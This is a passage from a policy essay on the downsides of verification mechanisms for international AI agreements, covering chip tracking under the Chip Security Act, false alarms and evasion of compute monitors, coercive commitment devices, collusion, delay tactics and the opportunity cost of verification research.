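Political pressure can narrow such a mechanism, as the Chip Security Act shows. The original bill (Huizenga, 2025) required the Commerce Department to study ways to check what exported chips were computing and to change how smuggled ones worked. The department could then have mandated extra features for any national security or foreign policy aim it thought appropriate. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) overstated the bill by saying it included a remote kill switch, which was only a subject for study at that stage.

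Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a version without those passages. It exempts chips inside the United States and does not direct the department to require kill switches. CAIS Action Fund's advocacy page *The Chip Security Act* overstates this by claiming that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, when the clause means only that the act itself does not require them. The department could still keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, which would help treaty inspectors but also anyone who wanted to watch those users.

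Even a narrow mechanism may drive customers away. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* warns that foreign buyers who distrust tracked chips could turn to Huawei, whose chips remain far behind American ones. American tracking would then cover a smaller share of the world's computing.

### False assurance

A state that relies on a faulty monitor is open to cheating, and it may also neglect its own intelligence gathering or stop looking for a better monitor. In the 1980s international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and reported nothing wrong, while Iraq was secretly trying to build a bomb.

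People can misread a monitor's results even when it works as designed. Suppose a state violates an agreement in 1 per cent of weeks. The monitor raises an alarm in 90 per cent of the weeks with a violation and in 5 per cent of the weeks without one. The table shows the average result over 10,000 weeks.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Violation** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **No violation** | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
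| **Total** | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15 per cent, are real. A government that retaliated after every alarm would usually punish a state that had complied. About one in 940 weeks without an alarm contains an undetected violation. That risk may be acceptable for a limit on large training runs, which take months, but not for a limit on something a state could finish in a week.

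As compliance improves, a larger share of alarms are false. If violations fell to 0.1 per cent of weeks, fewer than 2 per cent of alarms would be real. In the main example, requiring a second, independent check with the same accuracy to confirm each alarm would raise the share that are real from 15 per cent to 77 per cent. But the two checks together would miss 19 of the 100 violations instead of 10.

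The monitor is much less useful if the rival has learnt to evade it. If violations set off alarms no more often than lawful work did, a week without an alarm would give the verifier no information. The chance of a violation would still be 1 in 100, about nine times what the verifier believed.

Published accuracy figures often don't account for deliberate evasion. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody had systematically tested it against operators who disguised their work. Ansari fears that policies that ignore such operators will create a false sense of security and delay stronger tools.

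False alarms can also do damage directly. If a data centre had 100,000 tamper-sensing chips and each disabled itself by mistake once every ten years on average, it would lose about 27 chips a day. In export control, Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that responsible companies would bear most of the burden, including reporting false positives, while sophisticated smugglers would carry on much as before.

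Someone has to decide whether an alarm indicates a violation. MIRI's draft agreement would create an executive council that initially consisted of the United States and China. If the council needed both votes, each country could block a ruling against itself. A neutral panel could rule against either country, but a great power might ignore the ruling. Under the comprehensive test ban treaty, the monitoring organisation supplies data and member governments judge them. The organisation therefore doesn't have to accuse its own members, but governments' political interests can influence the judgment.

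A government may also have reasons to hide a violation it has found. The United States has sometimes kept quiet about other countries' nuclear violations because it feared that publicity would encourage more of them. States could reduce both problems by agreeing in advance on a series of responses, such as extra sampling, then a site visit, and retaliation only if the evidence held up, so that a single false alarm would do little harm.

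### Credible threats and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" because it can enable extortion and brinkmanship as well as cooperation. Suppose State A threatens to shut down data centres it shares with State B unless B makes a trade concession. B would lose 10 units by conceding, while a shutdown would make A lose 15 and B lose 40. B might doubt the threat because carrying it out would hurt A, but if A can credibly commit to the shutdown, B loses less by conceding.

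If A can still back out of its threat, B can safely refuse, because A would only hurt itself by carrying it out. But if a device will carry out the threat automatically, B does better to give up the 10. B might therefore install its own device that makes it unable to concede. If each state installs its device before learning of the other's, A loses 15, B loses 40, and neither can prevent it.

Credible threats are not always harmful, since deterrence depends on them and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists the inability to make them among the causes of failed cooperation. The danger depends largely on what a device can do. Tools that only monitor would add few new threats, and a device that only stops its owner's chips is a poor tool for extortion, but a system of joint licences could let two blocs threaten a third. Slow and reversible penalties would give governments time to correct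 a mistake. The evidence for this harm is mostly theoretical because nobody has built the strongest devices.

Commitment devices could also help companies fix prices. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) points out that cartels are hard to sustain partly because courts do not enforce illegal agreements. A device could enforce them instead. AI companies with a joint system for pacing research might use it to enforce a secret limit on the services they sell, and a confidential AI mediator could help them agree on that limit without leaving much evidence. Competition authorities could prevent most of this if they could inspect the system's rules and the mediator's instructions.

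Governments can collude against outsiders too. Coe and Vaynman argue that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. In a review published by ISSF, a forum on international security, the historian Leopoldo Nuti objects that they neglect wider causes, such as the Soviet Union's achievement of nuclear parity and its worries about West Germany.

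This collusion also benefited outsiders. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* credits superpower cooperation with underpinning the whole non-proliferation system. Other countries faced fewer nuclear-armed neighbours but had to accept a lasting inequality. An AI agreement between the United States and China could have a similar effect. MIRI's draft allows economic sanctions on countries that refuse to join, and countries with few advanced chips would have little say over its terms.

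### Research as a reason to wait

Leaders who do not want an agreement could promise to sign one as soon as verification is good enough, then keep raising the standard, as some opponents of the test bans did. Paying for research would let them look cooperative in the meantime.

Waiting does harm even if the leaders are sincere. MIRI's team argues that delay lets chips spread and gives states time to build secret facilities. If dangerous models already exist by the time states agree, inspectors will also have to control how people run them, which requires more intrusive checks than a limit on training. Suppose each year brings a 15 per cent chance that an agreement will come too late to help. After three years, an agreement would have a 61 per cent chance of still helping. Better tools would have to make it more than 1.6 times as valuable to justify the wait.

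The closest evidence comes from export control. According to Newsroom America, the chip industry publicly doubted tracking methods that Nvidia privately called feasible. Rehman notes that the Chip Security Act's deadline for basic tracking grew from 180 days to a year, and that improved mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after the act passed. Rehman assumes industry pressure caused the change, which is plausible but unproven.

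Research can also weaken the excuse that verification is impractical. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, CSET's Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner about a simulation of more than 10 million scenarios, in which physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed location checks. Opponents who call tracking too expensive now have to answer specific figures. A working prototype would put similar pressure on a government that called a treaty unverifiable.

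Governments could reduce the risk of delay by signing a limited agreement that existing methods can verify and setting a date to consider a stricter one. Before testing begins, they could also publish the results they would accept, so that everyone would see if an opponent later changed the standard.

### Opportunity cost and uses without a treaty

Verification research probably does not take much money from other work. The test cluster described earlier might cost tens of millions of dollars, while IFP recommends at least $84 million a year for the testing office CAISI and $80 million a year for a system to detect new pathogens early. The United States could easily afford all three.

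Advancing these technologies could draw scarce skilled people away from other security work. An engineer who designs tamper-resistant network taps could instead protect AI models from theft, and a specialist in proving software correct could help secure hospitals and power grids. IFP's proposal to use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of insecure code into a safer programming language would need some of the same expertise.

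Building defences makes society more resilient even if states never reach an agreement. IFP also expects it to raise the level of danger at which pacing becomes necessary. MIRI's team thinks defences will not be enough, because some attacks, possibly including biological ones, are much cheaper than the defences against them. IFP agrees that attackers have a large advantage in biology, but still wants to build defences because they take time. Neither group estimates how much good one more engineer would do in each field.

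Whether a verification tool is a better investment than a resilience project depends heavily on whether the tool would be useful without a treaty. Suppose the chance of a treaty is 10 per cent, and the tool would be worth 10 with a treaty and nothing without one. Its average value is 1, so a resilience project worth 2 in either case would be better. If the tool were worth 1.5 without a treaty, its average value would rise to 2.35, and it would be better than the project. This calculation leaves out the possibility that the tool itself makes a treaty more likely.

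| Tool | Use without a treaty |
|---|---|
| Proof of which model is running | Customers can confirm that they are getting the model they paid for |
| Confidential computing for audits | Outside auditors can examine a model more deeply without seeing its secrets |
| Timed location checks | Investigators get leads on smuggling; by one estimate, more than 450,000 advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025 |
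| Proof of what data a model was trained on | Rival companies can show each other that they left out dangerous virology research |
| Network taps and sealed checking facilities | Some use in domestic regulation, but little commercial demand |
| Joint licences and automatic penalties | Very little |

Harack adds that companies could save money if one verification system showed that they met several sets of rules, including industry standards and national laws.

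The first four tools in the table therefore look like good investments even to someone who doubts that states will ever limit AI. Joint licences and automatic penalties have the fewest other uses and the greatest potential for coercion, so there is little reason to build them before governments ask. Network taps and sealed facilities are a harder choice because a treaty would need them most, yet they would bring the least benefit without one. Funding small prototypes now and postponing mass production would complete some of the slowest engineering early and limit the loss if no treaty came.
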